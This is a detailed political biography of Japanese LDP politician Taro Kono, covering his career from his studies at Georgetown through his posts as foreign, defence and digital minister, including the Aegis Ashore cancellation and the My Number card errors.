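# Taro Kono: A Political Biography

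## Education, business and the first years in the Diet, 1963 to 2015

Taro Kono (born 10 January 1963) is a Japanese politician of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). Since 1996 he has represented a coastal district of Kanagawa Prefecture, next to Tokyo, in the lower house of parliament. He has been foreign minister, defence minister, minister for administrative reform, minister in charge of the COVID-19 vaccine rollout and digital minister, and he has run for his party's leadership three times without winning. He entered the cabinet only in 2015, after nineteen years in parliament during which he was best known for disagreeing with his own party.

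Japan's parliament, the Diet, consists of the House of Representatives (the lower house) and the House of Councillors (the upper house). The Diet chooses the prime minister from among its members, and the lower house prevails if the two disagree. The LDP, a conservative party, has governed for most of the period since 1955, so its president usually becomes prime minister. Its lawmakers form factions, groups that trade support for posts and for backing in leadership races. Kono belongs to the faction led by Taro Aso, a former prime minister. Voters do not choose the prime minister directly, so a politician who is popular with the public still has to win over colleagues.

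### Family and education

Kono's grandfather Ichiro was agriculture and forestry minister. His father Yohei entered the lower house in 1967 and became LDP president in 1993, just after the party had lost power, which is why he is one of the few LDP presidents who never became prime minister. He was later foreign minister and speaker of the lower house. He is best remembered for the Kono Statement of 1993, which he issued as chief cabinet secretary. In it the government apologised and acknowledged the wartime military's part in setting up "comfort stations", the brothels into which women from Korea, China and elsewhere were coerced. Yohei died on 8 June 2026, aged 89, according to Xinhua's *Japan's former LDP president Yohei Kono dies at 89* (2026).

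Taro Kono entered Keio University in Tokyo in 1981 to study economics and left after two months. He persuaded his father to let him study in the United States and went first to Suffield Academy, a preparatory school in Connecticut. Kono (2025) said in *Georgetown University Commencement Speech* that his English at that point "did not exist". He scored 280 in English on his first attempt at the American college entrance test and 380 on the second, when he numbered the sides of his pencil and rolled it for the questions he could not answer. Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service in Washington still admitted him.

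In his first year, Kono took a seminar on how American foreign policy is made, taught by Madeleine Albright, later US secretary of state. He sat silent through the first class, and Albright told him that if he had nothing to contribute he need not come back. When he explained that his English was poor, she answered that this was his problem. After that he made sure to speak first in each class, then let the others take over the discussion. He wrote his term paper on why William Fulbright, the long-serving chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, lost a primary election in 1974. He concluded that voters care more about the price of pork than about foreign policy.

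Kono worked on Senator Alan Cranston's campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination. Kim (2021), in *SFS Alumnus Kono Taro (SFS’86) Comes Second in Party Leadership Race Determining*, reports that he also interned for two years for Richard Shelby, then a Democratic congressman from Alabama. When Shelby ran for the Senate, Kono went south with him and read paper maps while Shelby drove the back roads between small-town speeches. Kono also studied in communist Poland, at the Central School of Planning and Statistics in Warsaw, which UC San Diego's *Taro Kono* lists alongside his Georgetown degree. While in Poland, he was detained overnight for visiting the home of Lech Wałęsa, the leader of the Solidarity trade union.

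Sources differ on when he graduated. *KONO Taro*, from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, gives the official date as December 1985, and Kono himself gives the same month. An older official CV from the same office, *Taro KONO*, has January 1985, which looks like a mistake. Georgetown counts him in the class of 1986 because the ceremony for his year, which he missed, took place in May 1986.

### Business and the 1996 election

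In February 1986 Kono joined Fuji Xerox, the photocopier company, in Tokyo. The firm already had an internal network with email, which was rare then, and he became an early supporter of working away from the office. Scrapbox's *KONO Taro and Information Processing*, a machine-made summary of an article he wrote in 2017, describes him buying a modem for just under a million yen to try working from home. Fuji Xerox then put him in charge of its site in what he called Japan's first satellite-office experiment, which was meant to let staff work near their homes. The site was in Shiki, a commuter town in Saitama Prefecture, north of Tokyo. Supervisors seem to have been a bigger obstacle than the equipment. They doubted that people would work out of their sight and were slow to let staff go there. Kono compared their scepticism with the resistance he met decades later when he tried to move a government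 agency out of Tokyo.

The company sent him to its Asia-Pacific arm in Singapore in 1991, according to the World Economic Forum's *KONO Taro*. In January 1993 he moved to Nippon Tanshi, a maker of electrical components in Oiso, Kanagawa, whose customers included Toyota and Panasonic.

He stood for the lower house in October 1996, aged 33, in the new Kanagawa 15th district, which included the cities of Hiratsuka and Chigasaki and bordered his father's constituency. He set up a campaign website, though his staff doubted it would be useful. He won by 13,297 votes. Asked how he compared with his father, he replied, "so what? There's only one Taro Kono." The family name probably helped him, but the later results were his own. His majority rose to 63,058 in 2000, 71,968 in 2003 and 103,280 in 2005. He describes his 2005 total of 186,770 votes as the second-highest any candidate had received in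 Japan; Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi received more in the same election.

A safe seat left him free to be difficult, but the party kept giving him jobs. In January 2002 he became parliamentary secretary for public management, a junior post that covered administrative reform, local government and putting government services online. He was senior vice-minister of justice from November 2005 to September 2006. In 2004 he became the party's assistant secretary-general and, that October, head of its Kanagawa branch, which made him the LDP's youngest prefectural chairman. He stepped down as branch head in 2007 after the party's candidate for governor lost. From September 2008 he chaired the lower house's Foreign Affairs Committee, where he steered through an agreement to move thousands of US Marines from Okinawa to Guam, partly at Japan's expense. After the LDP lost power in 2009, he ran for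 its leadership for the first time and lost, then served as deputy secretary-general and headed its international bureau.

### Iraq and public money

Kono first broke openly with the government in 2002, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq. He had become a director of the Foreign Affairs Committee in October, but resigned in protest two months later, accusing Foreign Minister Yoriko Kawaguchi of failing to explain the government's policy. He was later one of the few LDP members to oppose sending the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to Iraq.

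Kono disagreed with his own prime minister over the dispatch. Koizumi's cabinet decided on 9 December 2003 to send the troops for what the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Press Conference by Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi* (2003) calls humanitarian and reconstruction assistance. The law allowing it had passed the lower house that July with the votes of all three ruling parties. The Japan Times' *Dispatch bill passes the lower chamber* (2003) reports that even the two senior LDP men who abstained objected to the method of voting, as they wanted an open ballot on a bill that put soldiers' lives at risk. The lower house endorsed the dispatch on 31 January 2004, and the LDP then reprimanded Koichi Kato, Makoto Koga and Shizuka Kamei, three veterans who had stayed away from the vote, according to The Japan Times' *LDP trio reprimanded over vote* (2004). Kono was not among them, which suggests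 that he limited his opposition to argument. The dispatch went ahead, and Kono received his promotions in the party the same year.

Kono also supported tougher measures against North Korea, so this evidence alone does not make him a dove. He co-sponsored an amendment to the foreign exchange law that let Japan impose sanctions on North Korea without waiting for other countries. The upper house passed it on 9 February 2004, the same day it approved the dispatch, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Major International Events*. Kono also co-sponsored a companion law that allowed the government to close Japanese ports to North Korean ships.

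He was equally combative about spending. He sponsored a bill that would have forced the government to cut its voluntary payments to the United Nations by 10 percent a year until the membership of the Security Council changed. He also pressed for deregulation. In a profile by the Japan Subculture Research Center, he called the 2004 pension reform "a big failure" and said nobody else still talked about it. He blamed part of his difficulty on how the Diet works. Members who want to examine a ministry's programmes have to rely on committee staff, many of whom are on loan from the ministries. Kono could not hire or fire these staff, and he complained that the officials he was asking about soon learned of his questions.

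### The organ-transplant law

Taro Kono was on the winning side on organ transplants. In early 2002 his father, Yohei Kono, was in hospital with cirrhosis of the liver, and doctors proposed a transplant in late February. Yohei was reluctant at first but agreed because he wanted to stay in politics, according to The Japan Times' *Kono undergoes liver transplant operation* (2002). Taro donated part of his liver to him at Shinshu University Hospital that April.

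Organs from deceased donors were very scarce in Japan. The Organ Transplant Act of 1997 allowed doctors to take organs from a brain-dead patient only if the patient had agreed in writing beforehand, and ruled out donors under 15. It treated brain death as legal death only when the patient was to be a donor. Kono and another lawmaker, Yutaka Fukushima, drafted an amendment known as Plan A. It recognised brain death as death in general, dropped the age limit, and let the family consent if the patient had not refused.

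The bill took four years to pass. Kuramochi (2007) reports in *「脳死は一律に人の死」なのか？* ("Is brain death uniformly human death?") that Taro Nakayama, a senior LDP member, and three others submitted it on 8 August 2005, the last day of the session, and that it lapsed. Nakayama tried again in March 2006 with more sponsors, but Kono, by then at the justice ministry, was not one of them. A group around Tetsuo Saito had a rival bill, and by 2009 the lower house had four versions to choose from.

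Most of the debate was about whether the law should declare brain death to be death for everyone, including people who did not accept it. In committee on 27 May 2009, a member asked Kono why the bill did not spell out a right to refuse. Kono answered that a person's refusal would receive the fullest respect, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's record of the Diet debates, *国会審議の状況について* (2010). If someone did not accept brain death as death, or did not want to donate, doctors would neither carry out the legal test for brain death nor take organs. This conceded a good deal, because Plan A had a single definition of death on paper but let anyone who rejected it opt out.

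Most parties let their members vote as they wished, and on 18 June 2009 Plan A passed the lower house by 263 votes to 167. The Communists abstained because, they said, the house had not debated it enough, as The Japan Times' *Kids under 15 can be donors* reported. The upper house passed it on 13 July by 138 votes to 82, according to the U.S. Embassy Tokyo's *Japan Revises Organ Transplant Law* (2009).

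Accounts of Kono's role differ. GLOBIS Insights' *Taro Kono*, a speaker's profile, credits him with introducing the amendment and securing its passage, while the newspaper named Nakayama as its proposer. Kono seems to have been a co-author who advocated for it in committee. Donations increased after the revision took effect in 2010. Japan had recorded 86 donations from brain-dead patients before then. By the end of 2024 the total was 1,064, and in 843 of those cases the family alone had consented, according to *In-hospital systems for organ donation after brain death in Japan*. Demand has also grown. About 16,000 people are waiting for an organ, and about 600 a year receive one.

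### The nuclear fuel cycle

Kono's longest campaign, and the one that isolated him most, was against the nuclear fuel cycle. Spent fuel from an ordinary reactor still contains usable uranium, along with plutonium that formed while the reactor ran. A country can store and bury the spent fuel, or it can "close" the cycle by separating out the plutonium at a reprocessing plant and using it in new fuel. Japan chose to close the cycle. Its planners meant to burn the plutonium in fast breeder reactors, which produce plutonium as well as consuming it and so could, in principle, give a country with few resources of its own an almost endless supply of fuel. As a boy, Kono had read in comic books that breeders would power Japan for thousands of years.

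By the time he entered the Diet he no longer believed it. His fullest statement of the case is in the U.S. Embassy Tokyo's *Cablegate* (2008), a leaked confidential report of a dinner with American officials on 21 October 2008. He said that the breeder reactors had never arrived and that the prototype at Monju had been out of action since an accident in 1995. Instead of giving up on reprocessing, the power companies had turned to mixing plutonium with uranium for use in ordinary reactors. He argued that this was so expensive that Japan would do better to "buy a uranium mountain in Australia", and that customers were unknowingly paying for it through their electricity bills. He also said that Japan, which he called the "land of volcanoes", had nowhere safe to put the waste permanently.

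Kono's alternative was for Japan to replace the output of nuclear plants with power from natural gas as the plants reached the end of their lives, and to add renewable sources until the country eventually ran on renewables alone.

The disputed plant is at Rokkasho, on the north-east coast. Work on it began in 1993 and was due to finish in 1997, but it was still incomplete in 2014, after $22 billion had been spent, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Plutonium fever blossoms in Japan*. Yoshihiko Kawai, president of the company that owns the plant, argued that burying spent fuel would mean throwing away an energy resource. Kono himself pointed out a practical problem with cancelling reprocessing. The local government had agreed to hold nuclear waste only temporarily, and on condition that the plant would eventually reprocess it, so cancellation would leave the waste with nowhere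 to go.

Kono attributed the policy's survival to money and habit. Utility executives donated to the LDP, officials could not challenge their seniors' decisions, and the power companies advertised heavily. He claimed that the companies had made a television station drop the rest of a three-part interview with him by threatening to withdraw their advertising, but he gave no details. Within the party, Tokio Kano opposed him. Kano was a former executive of Tepco, the Tokyo power company, and held key energy posts in the Diet. By Kono's account, when he objected in committee, Kano would remark on "a strange voice in this room" and declare the decision more or less unanimous. Kano said that local residents had wanted the reactors, and called it "disgusting" that critics took him for Tepco's errand boy.

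Much of this is Kono's word against his opponents', but on cost he had support from inside the government. In 2004 four officials at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, the ministry Kono blamed most, wrote an internal presentation that put the cost of building, running and dismantling Rokkasho at almost $190 billion. They called the programme outdated and asked their superiors to publish the presentation. The Center for Public Integrity, citing a source with direct knowledge, reported that the ministry suppressed it and moved all four out of their bureau.

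The Fukushima meltdowns of March 2011 did not persuade the party to adopt Kono's position on nuclear power. He opposed building new reactors while the waste problem remained unsolved, a position set out in If You Love This Planet's *Kono Taro on Japan’s reaction to the Fukushima nuclear disaster*, and he helped to organise an anti-nuclear caucus in the Diet. By 2014, 60 of the 722 lawmakers were members. That February the government of Shinzo Abe, the LDP prime minister since December 2012, backed restarting some reactors and possibly building new ones to burn plutonium fuel. Sekiguchi (2014), in *Politics and Japan's Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, found the old reprocessing plan largely intact, with no clear use for the plutonium it would yield. In October 2015 Abe gave Kono his first cabinet post, and Kono stopped campaigning on the subject in public.

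## Cabinet posts from 2015 to 2021

Joining the cabinet bound Kono to policies he had spent years attacking. The anti-nuclear posts on his blog became unavailable soon after his appointment in October 2015, and he told reporters that he would now argue his case inside the government. As minister for administrative reform, he ran the annual public review of government spending, and that November his reviewers criticised several nuclear items, including a rarely used ship for carrying spent fuel. The review let him keep questioning waste in the nuclear programme without contradicting the cabinet on the programme itself.

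### Tokushima, 2015 to 2016

The Prime Minister's Office of Japan lists six titles for Kono in his first cabinet post. He was responsible for administrative reform, chaired the commission that oversees the police, and was in charge of disaster management when earthquakes struck Kumamoto in April 2016. His most unusual project was in consumer affairs, one of his lesser titles.

Abe wanted to move some government jobs out of Tokyo, and his government took proposals from prefectures that hoped to host a national body. Tokushima, a largely rural prefecture on the island of Shikoku, asked for the Consumer Affairs Agency, which deals with unsafe products and misleading sales practices. Kono promoted the move, which fit the belief he had held since working at Fuji Xerox that office staff could work remotely.

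The agency tested the move first. In March 2016 some of its most senior officials worked for a few days from Kamiyama, a small town in the prefecture, in a trial that The Japan Times (2016) described as limited in scope. In July, 43 staff, including the agency's head and nearly all its section chiefs, spent almost four weeks in the prefectural government building. The government's regional revitalisation headquarters published the results on 1 September in *政府関係機関の地方移転にかかる今後の取組について* ("Future work on moving government bodies to the regions"). Video calls worked well between two people, or when one person briefed others, but badly when a group had to settle a disagreement. The ministries also had no common video-conferencing system. The National Consumer Affairs Center, a related body that tests products, had to borrow laboratories that were open to other users, so it could not keep its tests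 confidential.

Kono put off the full move because of these difficulties, and he left the cabinet in the reshuffle of 3 August 2016. The headquarters then decided that work with the Diet, crisis management and law enforcement would stay in Tokyo. Tokushima would get a smaller office for research and pilot projects, with a review after about three years. The office opened in July 2017 and took on subjects from child product safety to e-commerce, according to The Japan Times (2017). The review led to another postponement of the full move. The office was much less than Kono had wanted, but it has lasted. It now has a grander name and also houses an international research centre, according to a 2026 brochure from Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency. The Cultural Affairs Agency, which Kyoto had requested under the same scheme, did move there in 2023.

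### Foreign minister, 2017 to 2019

After a year on the back benches, Kono became foreign minister on 3 August 2017. Abe picked him over Katsunobu Kato, largely for his English and his knowledge of international affairs. Kono was no softer than Abe on North Korea, although much of the foreign press had expected him to take a softer line, especially towards China, because his father had.

North Korea carried out its most powerful nuclear test a month after Kono took office. He urged other countries to cut diplomatic and economic ties with it, including governments that Japan did not usually lobby on the subject. He pressed Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, to put more pressure on North Korea, and sought Saudi Arabia's cooperation in a meeting with King Salman. His father publicly criticised the government's approach and wanted it to work more closely with China. Kono held his position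 when diplomacy resumed. Asked by a reporter in January 2019 about North Korea's demand for a reward at each step of disarmament, he replied that Japan's position had not changed and that the world agreed on complete, verifiable and irreversible dismantlement, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press Conferences*. North Korea kept its weapons, but Japan had little leverage of its own over that outcome, so it is hard to count it as Kono's failure in particular.

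Kono is commonly said to have made more than 100 visits to 59 countries in his two years as foreign minister. In an early 2018 interview on the foreign ministry's website, he said that in his first few months he had made 13 trips abroad, visited 25 countries (30 counting repeat visits), and held more than 70 meetings with foreign ministers. At that rate he would have passed 100 visits well before his term ended, so the total is plausible. It counts visits to countries, and one trip could include several. He said he travelled so much because personal relationships mattered in diplomacy as they did elsewhere.

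Relations with China improved. Wang Yi came to Tokyo in April 2018, the first official visit by a Chinese foreign minister in nearly a decade, and Abe went to Beijing that October. Kono helped prepare for better relations, but both governments wanted them, and he was not noticeably soft on China elsewhere. On a visit to New Zealand, also in October, he raised concerns about the debts of Pacific island states without naming China as the lender.

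Relations with South Korea got much worse. In October 2018 its Supreme Court ordered Nippon Steel to compensate Koreans whom the company had used as forced labour during the war. Japan holds that a treaty of 1965 settled all such claims. In December Japan accused a South Korean warship of aiming its fire-control radar at a Japanese patrol plane. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in January 2019 Kono promised "a firm response based on international law" on the labour question but would not say what it might be. That July Japan's trade ministry tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used in making chips and screens. Kono did not set that policy, but he became one of the public faces of the dispute. He summoned the South Korean ambassador on 19 July, interrupted him in front of the cameras and called his conduct "extremely rude". In August South Korea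 announced that it would end an agreement to share military intelligence with Japan, although it suspended that decision in November, after Kono had left the foreign ministry. His friendships with South Korean politicians do not seem to have made much difference.

### "Next question, please"

Kono's best-known press conference as foreign minister was one at which he refused to answer questions about four islands that Russia holds and Japan claims. Soviet forces seized the islands, which lie north-east of Hokkaido, near the end of the Second World War. On 1 December 2018 Abe and Vladimir Putin put Kono and Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, in charge of negotiating a peace treaty. Ten days later a reporter asked Kono about Lavrov's claim that Russia held the islands legally. Kono replied, "Next question, please," and gave the same reply to three more questions on the subject. The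 Japan Times (2018) reported that Kiyomi Tsujimoto, a senior figure in the main opposition party, said he was worse than Donald Trump and unfit for the post.

Kono apologised a week later, but only for his manner. He told reporters that he should have said he could not answer, and that he had come to see how it might look to people watching on YouTube. He thought the reporters themselves had known perfectly well that he would not reply. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press Conference by Foreign Minister Taro Kono* (2018) also records that he stayed silent because he did not want to stir up public opinion in Russia during the talks.

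A reporter from the Sankei newspaper asked Kono why Japan should not restate its own position when Lavrov was repeating in public that Japan must first accept Russia's ownership of the islands. Kono answered that Japan had to be discreet precisely because the Russians were talking so much. He then said that Japan would protest against new Russian military housing on two of the islands, but declined to answer when asked whether this meant that Japan still regarded them as its own. Keeping a negotiating position private is easy to defend, but this was the government's long-standing public claim, and his silence achieved nothing visible. The talks produced no treaty, and Russia broke them off in 2022 after Japan imposed sanctions over Ukraine.

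### Aegis Ashore

Kono moved to the defence ministry on 11 September 2019. His biggest decision there was to stop the purchase of Aegis Ashore, a land-based version of the radar and missile system that the American and Japanese navies use against ballistic missiles. The cabinet had approved two batteries in December 2017, about a month after a visit by President Trump (The Japan Times, 2020). The ministry planned to cover the whole country by putting one at the Araya training ground in Akita, in the north, and the other at the Mutsumi training ground in Yamaguchi, in the west.

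The problem was the booster, the first stage of the three-stage SM-3 interceptor, which drops away after burning out. At a meeting in Abu, a town near Mutsumi, in June 2018, local councillors asked where the discarded parts would land. From that August, the ministry promised that the booster would come down inside the training ground at Mutsumi, or in the sea at Araya. It planned to measure the wind just before launch and steer the missile accordingly, and believed new software would be enough to do this.

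The ministry had given its assurance before it knew whether it could keep it. According to the defence ministry's chronology, *イージス・アショアに係る経緯について* (2020), officials began to suspect early in 2020 that changing the software would not be enough, and in late May they established that the missile's hardware would also have to change. An American company had designed the booster, and Japan had neither the data nor the software to simulate its fall. The ministry had other reasons to be embarrassed. A year earlier, journalists had found mistakes in a site survey it had given Akita, and officials had then behaved badly at a public meeting there.

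Kono estimated that a fix would cost close to ¥200 billion (about $1.9 billion) and take ten years. The twelve years often given in reports is how long Japan and the United States took to develop the current version of the missile, according to the ministry's chronology. That work cost Japan about ¥110 billion, and the ministry used it to gauge how large the new project might be. The whole programme was due to cost about ¥450 billion, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Defense Minister*. Japan had signed contracts worth ¥180 billion and paid ¥12 billion of that, according to Kyodo News' *Japan to talk with U.S. over 180 bil. yen Aegis Ashore deal* (2020).

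Officials first told Kono on 3 June 2020. Abe and Yoshihide Suga, then chief cabinet secretary, heard the next day. Kono decided on 12 June to suspend deployment, told both men that evening, and announced the suspension on 15 June. Abe told reporters the following day that he had approved the halt at a meeting with Kono, according to Jiji Press' *Abe Vows to Consider Japan's Future Missile Defense Posture*. The ministry reported to the National Security Council, a committee of ministers chaired by the prime minister, on 24 June. On 25 June the ministry announced that it was giving up both sites and saw little prospect of finding others. Japan made both announcements, although some accounts say the United States announced the suspension. Jiji Press' *Japan to Scrap Aegis Ashore Deployment Plan* (2020) reported that an American defence official at first insisted that a suspension was not a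 withdrawal and expected talks on deployment to continue.

So the public knew nine days before the council formally took up the matter, although the council and the cabinet had made the original decision. Kono addressed this objection when he visited Akita on 21 June. According to Akita Prefecture's record of the meeting, he said that the ministry could halt the process but only the council could cancel it, and that he wanted a conclusion quickly. Local leaders found the distinction maddening. A residents' representative asked him whether he was apologising for a pause or for a cancellation.

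Most of the local anger was about the two years before the halt. Akita's governor, Norihisa Satake, praised Kono for correcting a mistake but called the ministry's handling slipshod, and the city's mayor said that officials had produced safety measures only after someone pointed out a problem. Two days earlier, Yamaguchi's governor had told Kono that the ministry should have examined the booster from the start, according to Jiji Press' *Kono Visits Yamaguchi to Apologize for Aegis Ashore Program Halt* (2020). The mayor of Hagi said that residents had been divided for nothing. The opposition Democratic Party for the People welcomed the halt but complained that the government had disregarded the Diet when it chose the system. Kono apologised in both prefectures. He told the Diet that the decision to buy the system had been right when the government made it, but that continuing was no longer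 reasonable.

A harder criticism concerned the merits of the decision. Aviation Week's *Japan Halts Aegis Ashore; Resumption Looks Unlikely* noted that nobody at the press conference had discussed whether a small risk from a falling booster might be acceptable if a nuclear missile was heading for a Japanese city. The government had also not explained why it could not go ahead with the northern site alone. On the first point, Satake, who had been receiving messages to the effect that a few dozen local casualties hardly mattered, said that a country must not plan from the outset to hurt its own citizens with its own defences. The ministry's September review took a middle position. It conceded that officials should have considered explaining the extreme circumstances of a launch and planning evacuations, instead of relying on a guarantee about where the booster would fall.

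I think the critics have the stronger argument about the booster, but Kono had inherited a promise that the ministry could not keep, and by then few local governments would have accepted a weaker one.

The financial case for Kono's cancellation of Aegis Ashore is less clear. In December 2020 the cabinet decided to put the radars on two new ships instead, which the ministry later priced at nearly ¥400 billion each. The Stimson Center's *Aegis Ashore Cancellation* described at the time how the decision also set off a wider review of defence policy, including the National Security Strategy.

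### Seals, fax machines and a suggestion box

Suga succeeded Abe on 16 September 2020 and put Kono in charge of administrative reform again. Suga had made cutting red tape one of his main themes and wanted a minister who would speak out about it, though some commentators saw the post as a demotion. Kono opened a suggestion box on his own website the day after he took office and promised to read everything. So many messages arrived that he closed it a day later. He reopened it on the Cabinet Office's website on 25 September and closed it again on 27 November. Kono acknowledged that the messages made work for the ministries that had to deal with them.

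His campaign against the hanko, the personal seal that Japanese people stamp on documents in place of a signature, went better. Abe had begun the effort by ordering a review in April 2020, when people were leaving home during the pandemic just to stamp and hand in forms, according to Japan Today's *Abe orders review of seal stamping custom*. Kono reversed the burden of proof, saying in Inquirer's *Japanese leader at ‘war’ with traditional ink stamp* that ministries would have to justify each seal they wanted to keep. The Cabinet Office notified all agencies on 24 September, according to the Library of Congress (2020), and six days later Kono tweeted that almost all the ministries had agreed. Suga then used his authority as prime minister to back the demand, telling every ministry to review its procedures.

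By 13 November the government had decided to drop seals from nearly 15,000 procedures and keep them for 83, such as car registration. The Japan Times (2020) reported that the government had set no timetable. The Diet removed the requirement from 48 laws in May 2021. The association of seal makers and retailers had protested after Kono posted a picture of a seal engraved with the words "abolish stamps". Arab News reported that the governor of Yamanashi, where many of the seals come from, asked for help for the industry.

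Kono expected fax machines to disappear once documents no longer needed seals. He argued in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2020) that officials often printed a document only because it needed a seal, then faxed it because it was already on paper. But removing the seal was not enough. When he asked ministries to stop faxing by the end of June 2021, their offices sent back about 400 objections, many of them about security, and he had to allow exceptions. He did not tackle floppy disks until his next ministry.

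### The vaccine rollout

On 18 January 2021 Suga also put Kono in charge of the COVID-19 vaccine rollout. He had less control than the title suggested, because the health ministry approved the vaccines and signed the purchase contracts, while municipalities booked the appointments and ran most of the vaccination sites. Kono was responsible for getting doses from the manufacturers to the municipalities and for coordinating ministries, doctors, wholesalers and hauliers. He also explained the rollout to the public, often on Twitter.

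Japan's health ministry had wanted trial results from Japanese patients, so it approved the Pfizer vaccine only on 14 February, about two months after the United States. Health workers got the first doses three days later, and people aged 65 and over had to wait until 12 April. Deliveries were small at first because the vaccine came from Europe and each shipment needed export approval from the European Union.

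The push for speed came mainly from Suga. On 7 May he set a target of a million doses a day, far above the rate at the time, and he had already ordered the defence ministry to open mass vaccination centres in Tokyo and Osaka. Daily doses passed a million in June. That month, companies and universities began vaccinating their staff and students with the Moderna vaccine.

Supply then fell behind, and Kono stopped taking new applications from workplaces in late June. Pfizer's deliveries were due to drop from 100 million doses in April to June to about 70 million in July to September, and cities that had just built up their capacity had to suspend bookings or cancel appointments. On 6 July Kono disclosed that Japan had received only 13.7 million of the 40 million Moderna doses it had planned for by the end of June. He had known of the cut since before the early May holidays. Local governments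 were furious because they had been hiring staff and opening sites at the national government's urging.

Kono replied that many municipalities were holding unused vaccine, and he wanted to send less to those with the largest stocks. He relied on the national vaccination record system, which his team had introduced that spring. Local officials objected that the system overstated their stocks because clinics were slow to enter the doses they had given. The dispute was partly about data, but Kono had also encouraged municipalities to speed up for two months while he knew that less vaccine was coming.

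The programme recovered over the summer. When Kono left the cabinet on 4 October, about 70 percent of the population had received at least one dose and about 60 percent had received two, which put Japan ahead of the United States despite its late start. By then Suga, who had staked his government on the rollout, had given up the premiership, and Kono had run to succeed him.

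## Digital minister, 2022 to 2024

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, who had beaten Kono to the LDP leadership in 2021, brought him back into the cabinet as digital minister on 10 August 2022. Kono held the post until 1 October 2024. He was also minister for consumer affairs at first and later for administrative reform, his third time in that role.

The government had opened the Digital Agency in September 2021, after the pandemic exposed how much it still relied on paper. The prime minister formally heads the agency, but the digital minister runs it. The agency controls much of the budget for the national government's computer systems and builds some itself. The minister can demand information from other ministries and send them formal recommendations, which they must take seriously, but he cannot order them to comply. He has even less control over health insurers and town halls, which enter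 much of the data.

### Floppy disks and outdated rules

The review of old rules began before Kono became digital minister. In November 2021 business leaders told a government commission that companies still had to submit some documents on floppy disks, and they asked for an online option, according to the Digital Agency's *Scrapping of Regulations Governing the Use of Floppy Disks*. In June 2022 the commission adopted a plan to search all existing rules for seven kinds of outdated requirement: inspecting a site by eye, auditing on the premises, repeating an inspection at fixed intervals, stationing a qualified person at a workplace, posting a notice on a wall, holding a course in a classroom, and visiting an office to read a record. Rules requiring disks were an additional category.

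The plan gave ministries three years, until June 2025. In October 2022, two months after Kono took over, the commission cut that to two years, according to the Digital Agency. At the end of August, Kono had used Twitter to declare war on floppy disks, saying that about 1,900 procedures required businesses to use a disk of some kind.

A general law on digital procedures already let people file most documents online, but it did not cover procedures whose own rules named a recording medium, so a company that had to file on a floppy disk could not legally send the same data over the internet. An act of June 2023 extended the general law to these procedures, as Japanese Law Translation's *About the Act to Advance Reforms of Digital Regulations* explains. The act also put many public notices online. Ministries could change most of the other rules by amending their own ordinances, without the Diet's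 approval.

Ministries also needed to know whether a machine could do what a rule required a person to do. By March 2024 the agency had run 32 technical trials covering about 460 rules, and it published the results in a guide matching technologies to requirements. It had also checked 93 bills for new requirements of the same kind, according to the Digital Agency's *Achievements and Progress*.

According to the Bangkok Post's *Japan finally phases out floppy disks*, the floppy disk rules covered mines, oil companies, liquor shops and shopping centres, and more than 1,000 were still in force long after Sony stopped making the disks in 2011. The last one concerned records kept by car recyclers. Officials were slow to notice that it needed a legal change, and then had to consult the public. The government repealed it on 28 June 2024. "We have won the war on floppy disks on June 28!" Kono told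 Reuters, in a report carried by Gulf Today as *Japan declares victory in effort to end government use of floppy disks* (2024).

The report said that the government had eliminated floppy disks from all its systems, which goes further than the agency's announcement. The agency had found 2,095 provisions on disks or similar media, abolished 1,034 that required them, and decided that the other 1,061 needed no change.

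By 10 September 2024, ministries had revised 7,835 of the 8,164 provisions that needed changing across all categories, or 96 percent, according to the Digital Agency. A year later, the agency put the figure at 8,017 of 8,162, and more than half of the remainder concerned written notices. This is a good result for a programme whose deadline had moved forward by a year. But these figures cover changes to legal texts, and an office that is now allowed to accept files online can still have staff and customers who prefer paper, a problem Kono had met with fax machines in 2021.

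### My Number and the health insurance card

Kono's other large project affected almost everyone in Japan. Each resident has a 12-digit number, called My Number, which officials use to match tax, pension and welfare records. The My Number card, which carries the number, a photograph and a chip, is voluntary. On 13 October 2022 Kono announced that the government would abolish the ordinary health insurance card in autumn 2024 and have patients use the My Number card instead. Critics said this made the card compulsory in practice, because Japan has universal health insurance.

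The government argued that doctors would be able to see a patient's prescriptions and that the card's chip would make it harder to use someone else's insurance. It also offered shopping points worth up to ¥20,000 to people who got a card, registered it for health insurance and named a bank account for state payments. Applications rose quickly, and crowds came to town halls for help.

Several kinds of error emerged in spring 2023. Some convenience-store machines that issue official certificates to cardholders printed other people's documents because of a software fault. In May, Kono asked the supplier, a Fujitsu subsidiary, to suspend the system while it checked for the cause.

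The health insurance errors arose when insurers' staff looked up My Numbers that new members had not supplied. Some staff searched the residents' register by name and date of birth without checking the address, and so picked a different person with the same details. The health ministry disclosed in May 2023 that insurers had made about 7,300 such errors between October 2021 and November 2022. In a handful of cases, someone had seen another person's medical information.

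By August 2023, the Digital Agency had found about 940 bank accounts registered on a stranger's record, up from 748 in early June. Residents had registered their accounts on shared terminals at town halls, and if one person left without logging out, the next person's account went onto the first person's record. A state payment could then have gone to the wrong person.

About 130,000 accounts seemed to belong to a relative of the person registered. Usually a parent had deliberately entered their own account for a child who did not have one. The rules required an account in the registered person's own name, though the money would still have gone to the family. The agency's system could not detect the mismatch because the residents' register listed names in Chinese characters and the banks listed them in phonetic script.

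Officials at the agency had heard of a stranger's account in summer 2022 and of the family accounts in February 2023, but they had not told Kono. The Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's privacy regulator, inspected the agency in July 2023. In September it issued administrative guidance, a formal instruction that stops short of an order. The commission found that the agency had not guarded adequately against the risk of shared terminals and had failed to pass early reports up to managers, so the same mistake kept happening.

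Kono apologised, and in August 2023 he said he would return three months of his ministerial salary. He maintained that people had entered data wrongly, that the My Number system itself was sound, and that the errors were no reason to stop. When the opposition called for a pause, he retorted in a June 2023 speech that the opposition had started the scheme. The Democratic Party had drafted the first bill while in government, although the Diet passed the law under Abe in 2013. Kono also suggested renaming the card, because people confused it with the number.

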